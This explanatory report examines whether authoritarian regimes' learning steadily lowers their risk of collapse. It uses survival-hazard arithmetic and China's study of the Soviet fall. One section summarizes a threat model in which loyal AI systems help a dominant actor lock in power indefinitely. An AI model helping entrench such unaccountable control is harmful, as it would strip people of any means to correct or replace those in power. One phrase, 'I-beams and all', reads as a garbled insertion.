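# Authoritarian learning and the falling risk of regime collapse

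## The claim that learning makes regimes steadily safer

Authoritarian learning occurs when experience changes what the rulers of an undemocratic state believe keeps them in power, in a way that can alter how they govern. The experience may be their own, such as an uprising that nearly succeeded, or it may come from watching another government fall. A much larger claim is that this learning makes regimes steadily safer. On this view, each crisis that a regime survives, and each foreign collapse that its leaders study, shows them one more way of falling that they can guard against. The yearly risk of collapse therefore keeps shrinking, and if it shrinks fast enough, the regime has a real chance of never collapsing.

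After the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Chinese Communist Party leaders studied the causes and resolved to avoid the same outcome.

A ruling party can be expected to try to learn from such an event. It is harder to say whether learning can make its rule permanent. That question is partly about politics and partly about arithmetic, and the arithmetic comes first because it determines what political evidence would be needed.

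### Regimes, collapse and hazard

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), political scientists who built a data set of how autocracies break down, define a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. For convenience, this report also counts the ruling group as part of the regime, so a regime collapses when the group loses power and its rules end. North Korea has had three leaders since 1948 but only one regime. A palace coup that replaces one general with another under the same arrangements is a change of leader, whereas the Soviet regime collapsed in 1991. The distinction matters for learning because a regime can outlast its ruler but lose any lesson that only the ruler had learned.

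The statistics of lifetimes supplies the vocabulary for risk over long periods. The hazard is the chance per year that a regime which has survived so far collapses now. Strictly it is a rate and not a probability, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the standard models of such risks, points out, but at low levels the two nearly coincide: a hazard of 2% a year means a 1.98% probability of collapse within the year. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over all the years in question. The chance of surviving those years, S, is then

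S = e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The exponential comes from the fact that surviving a century means surviving each of its moments in turn. Those chances multiply, and multiplying many numbers slightly below one gives the same answer as adding up the small risks and raising e to the minus of their total. A cumulative hazard of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, 2 leaves 13.5%, and 10 leaves about 1 in 22,000.

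### When a falling risk is enough

A regime whose hazard stays at 2% a year has a cumulative hazard of 2 over a century, which gives it about a 13.5% chance of surviving that long. Over a thousand years the cumulative hazard is 20 and the chance is about 2 in a billion. The regime has no maximum age, but it will certainly fall eventually. Something similar seems to hold in extreme old age. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) found that the risk of death levels off at around age 109, so the data show no fixed limit to the human lifespan, even though everyone eventually dies.

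If the hazard starts at 2% a year and halves about every 35 years, the first 35 years add 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, the next 35 add 0.25, the next 35 add 0.125, and so on. The total approaches 1 but never passes it, so the regime's chance of surviving for ever is e to the minus 1, or about 37%.

A hazard can also fall towards zero too slowly to give the regime any chance of lasting forever. Suppose it starts at 2% a year again and falls gradually, halving over the first 50 years, again over the next 100, again over the 200 after that, and so on. Each stage is half as dangerous per year as the one before but lasts twice as long, so each adds the same 0.69 to the cumulative hazard. That halves the regime's chance of survival at every stage, and the chance falls towards zero.

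| Yearly hazard | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 13.5% | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| 2% at first, halving every 35 years | 42% | 37% | 37% |
| 2% at first, halving after 50 years, then 100, then 200 | 33% | 5% | 0 |
| 2% at first, halving every 35 years, plus a fixed 0.1% | 38% | 13.5% | 0 |

A regime has a nonzero chance of lasting for ever if and only if its cumulative hazard stays below some finite limit, a condition this report calls convergence. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the same condition for the survival of human civilisation. It also appears in medical statistics, where a finite cumulative hazard means that some share of the population never experiences the event. Belzile and colleagues give the usual name for this share, the "cure fraction".

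In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out what anything, from data on a hard drive to a civilisation, would need in order to last indefinitely. If a regime's hazard in year n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit and the regime is certain to collapse eventually. If the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/n raised to any power above one, even 1.01, the sum is finite and the regime could last forever. With a power of 1.01, however, the sum is roughly a hundred times the first year's hazard, so a regime that began at 10% would have a negligible chance of permanence.

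The regime in the last row of the table fails for a different reason. Learning works as well as anyone could hope against most dangers, but it never reduces a remaining risk of 0.1% a year, such as the risk of nuclear war. This risk has little effect in the first century, but over ten thousand years it brings the chance of survival below 2 in 100,000. Eubanks uses the example of a comet that destroys every copy of the data at once to show that any constant risk to the whole, however small, is eventually fatal. A regime that hopes to last forever therefore has to keep reducing every kind of risk it faces, including kinds it has never experienced.

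"For ever" is an idealisation, because a regime on Earth could not outlast human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set aside natural catastrophes, and one estimate they cite puts the risk of extinction from these below 1 in 870,000 a year, so this limit is very distant on any political timescale.

The claim is hard to test on history because all three paths of falling risk give a regime a similar chance of surviving a hundred years, between 33% and 42% in the century column, yet only one gives it any chance of lasting forever. Shorter records are even less informative. The Chinese party has held power for some 35 years since the Soviet collapse, but a regime that learned nothing and faced a constant 2% annual risk of collapse would have an even chance of lasting that long.

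It also matters whether the claim is about autocracy as a form of government or about a particular regime. Eubanks distinguishes two ways to survive. One is to make many independent copies, as biological species do. The other is for a single system that cannot copy itself to keep getting better at predicting its surroundings. Autocracy can persist in the first way, with new dictatorships replacing those that fall, but a particular regime can survive only in the second.

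### The claim for institutions run by AI

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which dates from 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest published case that an institution could reach this kind of stability. Their case concerns a future with very advanced AI. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the report the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could use AI to entrench control for the long term.

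Finnveden and his co-authors make the learning claim in two passages. In one, they observe that an institution would not need to be perfectly stable from the start. A dominant actor might at first invest only enough to expect a few decades of stability, then use those decades to invest more and extend its expected lifespan to a few hundred years, and then further. Knowledge of how to build stable AI systems could accumulate along the way. In the other, they concede that even a society in which loyal AI systems carry out or watch every action would make occasional mistakes, but they add that each time someone noticed one, the system could adapt to make such mistakes less likely.

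Suppose, to illustrate the gradual route with invented numbers, that an institution begins with an expected lifespan of 30 years, a hazard of about 3.3% a year, and spends 30 years raising that lifespan to 300 years. Another 30 years of work raises it to 3,000, and so on. The stages add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, so the chance of lasting for ever is about a third. If the institution instead slows down as it becomes safer, taking 300 years to make the next improvement and 3,000 to make the one after, every stage adds 1 and the sum has no limit. It then has no chance of lasting for ever, even though its annual hazard keeps falling. To have any chance, it must keep making each improvement well before its current expected lifespan has passed.

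The Forethought report states its strong assumptions openly. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. For threats from people or from disloyal AI, it also assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI agents reliably loyal to its goals, and wants to keep power for as long as possible. The report makes a claim about what would be feasible, not about what anyone will do.

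They regard the arguments about preserving information and fending off disruption as solid, but are less sure that AI systems would adopt the intended goals and never drift from them, since they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could manage it. Setting aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not possible, and cautiously put the chance at no less than 20%. A 50% chance of lasting even one million years requires an average hazard of about 7 in 10 million a year, nearly 30,000 times lower than 2%.

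How much of this transfers to a present-day dictatorship? Rather little, I-beams and all, if learning has to bear the load alone.

In the Forethought scenario, the risk of collapse is low mainly because the regime dominates the world and its machines are loyal. The report lists the usual causes of collapse in past states: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion from within. A single world power has no foreign enemies, AI systems need not age, and automated security forces do not change sides. Learning from mistakes then deals with the small risk that remains. An ordinary regime still has neighbours, mortal leaders and soldiers who may refuse an order, so learning would have to bring the risk down from nearly its full level.

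Other writers who take the possibility seriously give it low odds. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia below 1%. Its rough calculation covers about the next century, and it describes the result as very uncertain. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, leans towards thinking that even an advanced civilisation would find it hard to keep its goals fixed. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a system that rewrites itself a billion times, with some independent chance of error each time, is bound to go wrong. The same reasoning applies to a regime that keeps reforming itself. If each reform carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the regime down, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand reforms, before counting any outside threat.

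### The argument in five premises

The idea also circulates informally about ordinary autocracies. A forum draft from 2026 has the line "even dictatorships are learning institutions". To get from that line to a chance of permanence takes at least these premises:

1. Regimes draw lessons from their own near-misses (crises that could have ended them and did not) and from the collapse of others.
2. The lessons are sound, and the regime keeps them.
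3. Opponents and changing conditions do not cancel the gain.
4. The remaining hazard falls fast enough for the cumulative hazard to converge.
5. AI strengthens one or more of these steps.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a regime's hazard falls, but premise 4 is also needed to show that the regime has a chance of lasting forever. If a regime learned enough to cut its annual hazard from 2% to 1% and then learned nothing more, its chance of surviving a century would rise from 13.5% to 37%, but it would still be certain to fall eventually. The argument can therefore be wrong about permanence and still be right that learning keeps some autocracies in power for decades longer.

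The next three sections test premise 1, covering in turn what counts as learning, China, and the governments that watched the colour revolutions and the Arab uprisings. Policy changes after a crisis are easy to find. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, Chinese protesters held up blank placards in nationwide demonstrations against covid restrictions in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing since the pandemic began. It is harder to tell whether the leadership had come to believe something new or had given way under pressure.

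A separate section covers premise 2 and whether lessons from failures and near-misses are sound and last. The section on how opponents learn covers premise 3. A toy game in Eubanks shows why that section also covers changing conditions. A player survives by acting only on odd-numbered turns, which are always safe until turn 999, which is deadly. Nothing in the first 998 turns could have warned the player, and a longer run of success would only have made the rule look more reliable.

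The section on whether the risk falls fast enough covers premise 4. One difficulty is that a regime that learns from near-misses has fewer of them to learn from as it grows safer. Two later sections cover premise 5, one on AI monitoring and the supply of warnings, the other on AI analysis, memory and simulation. Jie (Jason) Lian raised a doubt about premise 5 in the Journal of Democracy in October 2026, arguing that AI lets autocrats see far more than before, but they still depend on people to enforce their orders, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

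## What counts as authoritarian learning

The Chinese government may have retreated on covid restrictions because its beliefs changed or because it was forced to. The difference matters for the claim that learning makes regimes steadily safer, because a new belief can carry over to the next crisis, while a forced concession may not. Not all researchers use this distinction to define learning, and how much authoritarian learning they find depends partly on their definition.

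### Competing definitions

Hall and Ambrosio's (2017) overview of the concept, *Authoritarian Learning*, describes a process by which autocracies "adopt survival strategies based upon prior successes and failures of other governments". The lesson has to come from abroad, and the regime has to adopt something because of it. This excludes a government that reorganised its army because its own generals nearly overthrew it, and one that studied a foreign revolution but decided to change nothing.

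Hall's *Introduction* (2023) to a book on Belarus, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine widens this definition to include lessons from a country's own past and from democracies. Russian lawmakers, for instance, based their 2012 "foreign agents" law on an American statute but made it more restrictive. The law requires organisations with foreign support to register as foreign agents. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, had already defined learning as any change in beliefs, skills or procedures that comes from observing and interpreting experience. Hall objects that this describes the result of learning rather than the process, but ends up using much the same test. Beliefs are hard to investigate in these countries, so the book uses changes in tactics, laws and institutions as evidence of learning. This makes the research practical, but a new law is a change in procedure whatever the reason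 for passing it, so it doesn't by itself show that learning took place.

The political scientist Steven Heydemann sets a stricter standard in *Transnational Diffusion and Cooperation in the Middle East* (2016), a collection from the Project on Middle East Political Science. In his view, learning has to produce lasting changes in how the people and institutions that maintain a regime behave. A president's private insight does not count until ministries and police forces work differently because of it. Under a later and much broader definition, autocratic actors learn whenever they judge ideas, rules, norms or practices by their observed usefulness. This definition includes would-be autocrats in democracies and, because it doesn't require any change, rulers who consider a neighbour's policy and reject it. Its weakness is that almost every government would meet it.

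In *Authoritarian Regime Learning*, Bank and Edel (2015) compare how four Arab governments reacted to the protests of 2011. They treat learning and policy change as separate, so they can ask whether a regime drew a lesson even where its policy stayed the same, a question that Hall and Ambrosio's wording rules out.

Dimitrov (2024), in *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party*, prefers the term "adaptive change", in which a regime suffers a shock, its leaders draw lessons, and they change policy accordingly. This adds a link between a particular lesson and a particular policy. It leaves out study in quiet years and lessons that never became policy. Dimitrov also borrows a definition of learning from research on animals, as acquiring behaviour that solves a problem, such as feeding, after the environment changes. Taken literally, this would make it true by definition that learning makes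 regimes safer, because only behaviour that solves the problem would count as learning.

Authoritarian learning is better defined as a change in what rulers believe keeps them in power. The belief may be mistaken, and they may never act on it.

### What only looks like learning

Governments don't copy each other only because they think a policy works. In the opening paper of the POMEPS collection, Thomas Richter and André Bank separate learning from emulation. A government that learns recognises a problem and looks for a solution in the experience of others, whereas one that emulates adopts a practice to fit the norms around it. Hall cites research showing that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have identically worded laws on assembly, civil society and political participation. The parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which harmonises its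 members' legislation, was probably a major reason for this. Identical wording rules out coincidence, but it is poor evidence that officials in Tajikistan had examined what such a law did in Russia.

Outside help can keep a regime in power even if no one in the regime changes their mind. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of Arab monarchies, gave such help when it intervened in Bahrain during the 2011 uprising. Heydemann distinguishes cooperation from learning because either can happen without the other, but the two sometimes overlap. For example, Iran trained militias loyal to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and helped reorganise the security forces for urban warfare, which gave those forces skills they had lacked. Unlike troops and money, which last only while the ally is willing to send them, these skills may remain after the trainers leave.

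Similar threats also produce similar responses. Marc Lynch, who introduces the POMEPS collection, points out that Arab governments had little need to learn from abroad how to jail dissidents or censor the media. Timing can also mislead. Tunisia's governing Islamist party, Ennahda, gave up power soon after Egypt's army overthrew the Muslim Brotherhood government in 2013. Monica Marks, who studied the decision closely, attributed it more to Tunisian politics and the party's internal affairs than to events in Egypt, though many observers had seen it as a reaction to the overthrow. Ennahda was not a dictatorship, but researchers who study dictatorships can misread timing in the same way.

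The survival of less vulnerable regimes can also look like learning. In a hypothetical group of 100 regimes that never learn, half face a constant 1% annual hazard of collapse and half a constant 5%, so the average is 3%. After fifty years, about 30 of the low-risk regimes and about four of the high-risk ones remain, and the average hazard among the survivors is about 1.5%. Anyone comparing old regimes with young ones would find the old ones safer and might well credit their experience.

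### How a failed uprising can deter the next

A single regime can also become safer after a crisis without learning anything. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) shows this with a model that covers currency crises and bank runs as well as revolutions.

In the political version, each of a large number of citizens decides in every period whether to attack the regime. The regime has a fixed strength, θ, and falls if the share of citizens who attack is at least θ. One with a θ of 0.3 falls if 30% attack, and one with a θ above 1 cannot fall at all. Attacking costs c, a number between 0 and 1, and a successful attack pays each participant 1. A participant therefore ends up with 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, while staying at home yields 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from joining is

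p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c

so joining makes sense only when p is at least c.

Nobody outside the regime knows θ, the regime's strength. Citizens share a rough initial idea of it, and each also receives private hints that accumulate over time. In the first period, citizens who infer from their hints that the regime is weak attack, and the regime falls if θ is at or below a threshold θ₁. If the regime survives to the second period, everyone knows that θ is above θ₁. Each citizen raises their estimate of the regime's strength and, knowing that the others have done the same, expects fewer of them to attack. If no new information arrives, nobody attacks again.

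Suppose a citizen thinks a march by 40% of the population would have a 50% chance of toppling the regime, and c is 0.4. The citizen marches, because the chance of success is greater than c. If 40% do march and the regime survives, the chance that another march of the same size would succeed falls to zero, so the citizen stays at home.

θ stays constant throughout. The rulers in the basic model make no decisions and cannot learn, yet their hazard falls after the failed attack, possibly to zero. Surviving a larger attack creates a stronger deterrent, because it rules out more of the ways the regime might have been weak.

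The calm may not last, because citizens give less weight to the regime's earlier survival as they gather more private information. Whether they ever attack again depends on their initial beliefs. If they initially thought the regime was strong, few joined the first attack, so its failure revealed little about the regime's strength and another attack eventually becomes possible. The first failure can deter them permanently if they initially thought the regime was weak. In extensions of the model, public news or a loss of regime strength can also end a calm phase. Angeletos and colleagues also find that citizens who can see roughly how large the last attack was may become willing to attack again immediately.

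A quiet decade after a failed uprising is weak evidence that the rulers learned from it. If they learned well, the regime should now survive an attack that would once have brought it down. Nobody can observe that directly until such an attack comes, so researchers look for evidence of the learning itself.

### Evidence from secretive governments

Evidence supports learning to the extent that it would be surprising if no learning had taken place. A crackdown after a protest is very weak evidence of learning, because almost any autocracy would have done the same.

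Internal documents are a much better guide to what insiders think than speeches or press reports, which the party chose to make public for its own reasons. Dimitrov uses Chinese papers known as *neibu*, which officials wrote for circulation inside the party and state, without expecting outsiders to read them. Officials writing for their superiors may still slant what they write, and the papers that reach foreign libraries are unlikely to be a random sample.

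In Syria, the Commission for International Justice and Accountability obtained government papers from 2011. They show local security offices reporting on protests to a central crisis committee, and the committee ordering harsher treatment of detainees. Heydemann treats the papers as unusually good evidence of how a new policy spread through the security services. They are weaker evidence of what the committee's members believed, since officials who had learned nothing might have issued the same orders in a panic.

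A regime that assigns people to study another regime's collapse has at least tried to learn. In 2005, the Belarusian security service compiled a dossier on earlier protests at home and on the "colour revolutions", the uprisings that had removed leaders in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. According to Hall, embassy staff in Kyiv gathered the material on Ukraine. The evidence of learning is usually weaker. When Nikolai Patrushev, then head of Russia's Security Council, flew to Algiers in 2012, the council's website mentioned only talks about the situation in the Middle East. In *The Authoritarian International*, a blog post on the same research, Hall (2023) interprets the visit as a fact-finding mission, because Algeria had contained protests of the kind that toppled the rulers of Egypt and Tunisia. That is plausible, though security officials visit each other for many other reasons.

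Evidence that a lesson came before the policy it is supposed to explain helps establish learning, but a close fit between the two is stronger evidence. In 2006 the Belarusian authorities let protesters set up a tent camp in central Minsk, then cleared it with heavy force, which brought further Western sanctions. In 2010 the security forces kept crowds from gathering there at all. Hall, relying on interviews, calls the speed of the later crackdown a direct lesson from the earlier failure. The claim is persuasive because the new policy addressed what had gone wrong. Heydemann lists growing similarity between regimes among the signs from which researchers usually infer learning, but this is much weaker evidence because copying and pressure from allies also produce it.

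*Have Middle Eastern Leaders Learned from the Arab Uprisings* tries to measure belief directly, using an Arabic-language coding scheme to compare leaders' political beliefs before the uprisings with their beliefs from 2011 to 2018. Belief is the right thing to measure, but the study infers it from what leaders say, and they may have other reasons for saying it. Levy notes that Western leaders invoked the "lessons of Munich", the failed attempt to appease Hitler in 1938, over Korea, Suez, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. Some may have drawn a real lesson from Munich, while others may have wanted a respectable argument for a decision they had already made.

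Secrecy makes all these kinds of evidence scarce. Leaders who want to pass for democrats do not publicize their discussions of how to restrict foreign funding for civic groups. Hall admits that mapping who learns from whom involves guesswork, and suspects that most of the learning happens out of researchers' sight; one interviewee said that officials do much of their talking in state sanatoria. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one would expect a lack of evidence whether or not officials were learning from each other.

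### Learning, policy change and lower hazard

Even a well-documented lesson leaves open whether policy changed because of it and whether the regime became any safer. Plümer, in *When does policy learning lead to policy change*, a paper about governments in general, divides the path from learning to policy into a change in beliefs, a change in preferences and a change in what the government does. The process can stop partway. Policy can also change with no learning behind it, as in one of the four outcomes that a study cited by Plümer identified in an Italian food-stamp scheme. For autocracies there is the further question of the hazard. These are three separate facts, each of which needs its own evidence, and they come apart easily:

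| Case | Rulers' beliefs changed | Policy changed | Hazard fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lesson, but the regime survives | Yes | Yes | No |
| True lesson, but the rulers cannot act on it | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbour's law copied without study | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Failed uprising deters the next one | No | No | Yes, for a time |

The government of Belarus learned a false lesson and survived. It took from Soviet law the idea of punishing "social parasites", meaning people without work, but it taxed them instead of sending them into internal exile as the Soviet Union had. The tax set off the first nationwide protests under President Alyaksandr Lukashenka. Hall counts similar policies among the causes of the 2020 protests, which the regime also survived. Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych also learned a bad lesson, but he fell from power. He had concluded that Leonid Kuchma, president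 until 2005, tolerated too many rival factions, so he shut them out of power and money. When mass protests came in the winter of 2013–14, members of the alienated elite helped to depose him. We can't tell which lesson was sounder from the fact that one regime survived and the other collapsed.

Bahrain comes closest to the case of rulers who learn but cannot act. Bank and Edel use it to show that a regime's internal power structures, regional and international pressures, and state capacity can all obstruct policy changes that rulers have learned to want. Whether rulers can act depends largely on whose cooperation the policy needs. Heydemann found that Syria's leaders could force new practices on their own security services, but when they restricted imports in 2011, business owners resisted and the government soon backed down. A correct lesson that rulers cannot apply leaves the risk of collapse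 unchanged, although they may be able to apply it later.

The copied law is the hardest to classify. It would probably count as learning if any change in procedure is enough. On Hall and Ambrosio's definition, it would count only if the government copied the law because it had worked in a neighboring country. On a definition by belief, a government that never asked whether or why the law worked has learned nothing, even if the law makes it safer. This distinction matters because officials who do not know why a law works are badly placed to notice when it stops working or to design a replacement. Copying can lower the hazard once, but it gives no particular reason to expect the hazard to keep falling.

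## China's study of 1989, the Soviet collapse and the Arab Spring

Since 1989, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders have sponsored research into why other communist parties lost power, argued about the answers and changed policy because of them. Perhaps no other autocracy has left so much evidence of such study, so if learning makes regimes steadily safer, the effect should be easiest to see in China.

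### A near-miss at home and ten collapses abroad

In the spring of 1989, students in Beijing's Tiananmen Square called for political liberalisation like that under way in the Soviet Union, and protests spread across the country. Workers protested separately over high inflation and government plans to end the "iron rice bowl" of lifetime state jobs and benefits. On 4 June the leadership used tanks to clear the square. On the same day Solidarity, the independent trade union, won a surprise victory in the first round of Poland's elections. By the end of 1991 communist rule had ended in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Romania, Albania, Yugoslavia, Mongolia and the Soviet Union. It survived only in China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba.

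Jude Blanchette, in a chapter of Chiu, Kardon and Kelly's *The Life of the Party* (2025), traces the party's "siege mentality" to the times it was nearly destroyed, beginning in 1927, when its Kuomintang allies turned on it. But Dimitrov argues that the double shock of 1989 to 1991 was more threatening than anything since the party took power, including Mao's death in 1976. When Mao died, the Chinese leadership knew that every other communist party to lose its founding leader had survived. By the end of 1991, however, ten communist regimes had fallen after an average of 48 years in power. Neither long experience nor their armies and secret police had saved them, which gave the Chinese party reason to doubt that force would be enough, even though it had just crushed a revolt.

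### How the party studied the collapse

Dimitrov counts dozens of leaders' speeches and thousands of Chinese articles and books on the lessons of the Soviet collapse. Every party leader since Mao has called study sessions on the collapse for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, according to the Lowy Institute's *China's communists guard their future from the past*. The party also commissioned major inquiries, including one led by the historian Shen Zhihua in 2008. Staff of the central party office and its agencies voted the resulting book one of their ten most popular.

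Officials who did not read the research could watch several documentaries on the Soviet collapse that the party made for internal screening. The deputy head of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced an official six-part series that featured many former Soviet leaders. Its makers put much of the blame for the collapse on the Soviet party's decision to amend Article Six of the constitution, which had guaranteed the party's monopoly on power.

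The longest inquiry ran from 1993 to 2004. Its political sponsor was Zeng Qinghong, a close ally of the party leader Jiang Zemin, according to The Diplomat's *The CCP’s Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union’s Collapse*. The results came out at a plenum, or full meeting, of the party's Central Committee in September 2004. China Daily's *CPC party sets to enhance ruling capabilities* (2004) reported that this was the first plenum in 55 years of party rule to make the party's ability to govern a major topic. The meeting adopted a 36-page decision, and the official summary in the USC US-China Institute's *Chinese Communist Party publishes key policy document on governance capability* (2004) calls the subject a matter of "the life and death of the Party". In January 2005 the party began a planned 18-month education campaign for its members. One aim was to strengthen the party's ability to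 govern, according to an analysis from the Hoover Institution.

A decade of research preceded the decision and the campaign to put it into practice. This order is good evidence that the leadership was trying to learn, since officials probably would not have gone to such trouble if they thought they already knew the answer.

### The first diagnosis was a party that had stopped adapting

Shambaugh's *China's Communist Party* (2008), which draws on internal party documents and interviews, lists the lessons the party took from the collapse. According to The Diplomat, Shambaugh sorts them into four groups. Politics has the most, with 17, including the overconcentration of power and the party's dominance of the state. Another 15 concern society, such as dogmatic intellectuals and disillusioned young people, and 14 concern the economy, including stagnation, overcentralisation and a bias against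 capitalism. (The article gives the total as 44, although its groups add up to 52, so the counts are only a rough guide.)

Only six of the lessons are about international factors. Four cover Moscow's own mistakes, such as the arms race and its domination of client states. The other two cover Western containment and "peaceful evolution", the supposed Western strategy of gradually undermining communism through trade, culture and pressure over human rights. On this account, the Soviet party fell mainly because it had grown rigid, and Western actions were a secondary cause.

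In the 2000s the party loosened its control somewhat, as the diagnosis had recommended. It experimented with competitive elections for township governments and let more citizens take part in making policy. Yu Keping, a leading party theorist, drew national attention by arguing that democracy is a good thing. Munro examined the lessons establishment intellectuals drew from the Soviet collapse about "semi-competitive" elections to the national legislature, in which voters would choose among several candidates while one party stayed dominant. None of this came close to letting anyone compete with the party for power.

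In its *Decision on Strengthening the Party's Ability To Govern* (2004), the Central Committee also warned that hostile forces had not given up their plans to westernise and divide China.

### Four threats and four changes of policy

Dimitrov sorts the party's response to both shocks by four threats it identified: economic stagnation, discontent over living standards, ideological subversion and political pluralism. He matches each threat with a change of policy. The evidence that the lesson caused the change is much stronger for some policies than for others.

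To avoid stagnation, the party let private business grow but kept control of large state firms. After 1997 it privatised many smaller ones under the slogan "grasping the large and letting go of the small". Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, has said the private sector accounts for more than 60% of national output and 80% of urban jobs, though Dimitrov warns that "private" covers too many kinds of firm for exact figures. Market reform had begun in 1978, so the events of 1989 may explain how China reformed but cannot explain why. Chinese officials had watched Russian tycoons buy state assets in the 1990s and then gain power over the government, and they prevented Chinese tycoons from doing the same.

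The link between these lessons and policy is strongest in the treatment of workers. The party had passed a framework for bankruptcies in 1986 and knew that state firms were inefficient, yet it put off restructuring them for nearly a decade. State employment grew from 103 million in 1989 to 112 million in 1994. Spending on consumer price subsidies rose from 31.7 billion yuan in 1988 to 71.2 billion in 1998, but prices more than doubled, so the subsidies hardly grew in real terms. When the layoffs came, workers stayed attached to their firms for three years, with pay, benefits and retraining, before they counted as unemployed. Dimitrov traces this caution to the protests of 1989 and to the study of Eastern Europe, where sudden mass unemployment had turned voters against the reformers. The delay was expensive, and the government would have had little reason to pay for it without those lessons.

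The party combined censorship with the promotion of Chinese culture to counter foreign ideas. Censors admit at most 34 foreign films a year on revenue-sharing terms, and the foreign share of cinema viewing fell from 55% in 2012 to 12% in 2021. This is weaker evidence of authoritarian learning, because the fall came two decades after the Soviet collapse, the pandemic held back many Hollywood releases at the end of the period, and other countries protect their film industries for commercial reasons. A study of Peking University students, cited by Dimitrov, is a better test of whether such policies work. It found that students who had taken a new, more ideological politics course at high school trusted officials more and thought less of Western-style democracy.

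The remaining policy was to bring potential rivals into the party. Membership doubled from 49.5 million in 1989 to 99.2 million in 2023, while the population grew by about 30%. Business owners could join from 2001, and by 2010, 70% of those who had joined were party secretaries of their own firms. A business owner inside the party is easier to watch and has less reason to fund an opposition. The party had in mind Poland, where Solidarity had ten million members in a country of 36 million before the government banned it in 1981.

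### How the lesson of the Soviet fall changed

In 2011, for the twentieth anniversary of the collapse, a new party study reached a different conclusion. According to The Diplomat, it shifted the blame from the Soviet system to its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whom it accused of pursuing democracy blindly, privatising too fast and giving up the Soviet party's ideological monopoly. It also said the West had contributed to the collapse by cultivating a pro-Western "fifth column". A volume from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure*, likewise argues that Gorbachev's "humanistic and democratic socialism" gradually led to a multi-party system. An official narrative quoted in another article in the Jamestown series defends Stalin as a great Marxist whose errors were minor.

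Xi went further after he took over in November 2012. The next month he told officials that the Soviet party had lost its beliefs and that nobody had been "man enough" to stop Gorbachev. In a speech on 5 January 2013 he blamed "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that contradict the official one. He said the Soviet party had let people reject Lenin, Stalin and its own history, and that its members then became confused, its branches stopped working and it lost control of the army.

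The claim about the army is questionable. Hart, a former American diplomat, notes in *Soviet Lessons for China Watching* that the Soviet military and security services stayed loyal until quite late. Their defection looks more like a result of the collapse than a cause of it.

Policy followed the new interpretation. In 2014 Xi made "cultural security" part of national security. A 2018 law made it an offence to defame revolutionary heroes, and in 2021 local officials across the country had to study a documentary that attributed the Soviet collapse mainly to historical nihilism.

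| Question | Inquiry completed in 2004 | Official account under Xi |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with the Soviet party? | It had become rigid and dogmatic | It had lost its beliefs and its discipline |
| Was too much power at the top a danger? | Yes, it helped cause the collapse | No, a party needs a strong core leader |
| What was the mistake over the Stalinist system? | Keeping too many of its features | Denouncing it |
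| How much did the West matter? | Little | A great deal |

The accounts that blame rigidity and disorder for the Soviet collapse may both be partly right. Years of stagnation gave Gorbachev a reason to reform, and his reforms then removed the controls that had held the regime together. A rigid regime may be most fragile when it loosens control. But the first account implies that leaders should spread power and tolerate criticism, while the second implies that they should do the opposite. The Soviet case cannot show which advice is right, because the Soviet Union was rigid before it became disorderly.

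The party may have had good reasons to start worrying more about losing control than about ossification. Between the two studies, it had seen crowds bring down governments within weeks in the colour revolutions and the first Arab uprisings. Protests in China also rose from 87,000 in 2005 to 165,000 in 2013, according to research that Dimitrov cites.

In *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, by Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues, Dimitrov attributes the new lesson to domestic political priorities rather than to better research on the Soviet Union. In the 1990s Chinese scholars studied how economic performance, ethnic mobilisation and military spending contributed to the collapse, and compared the Soviet Union with Eastern Europe and Mongolia. They no longer do work of this kind. A former student told The Diplomat that Shen, who had bought his own collection of Soviet archives in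 Russia and presented his findings to Jiang, has had to turn to other subjects. Elizabeth Perry, writing in the same work as Dimitrov, suspects that Xi got the idea of historical nihilism from the party theorist Wang Huning. Wang had borrowed his warnings about nihilism from Allan Bloom's *The Closing of the American Mind*, a critique of American universities.

The new lesson was also more convenient for Xi than the earlier warning about overconcentrated power. The 2021 campaign taught officials that a party needs a strong leader whom everyone supports, and a year later Xi broke with recent custom by taking a third term.

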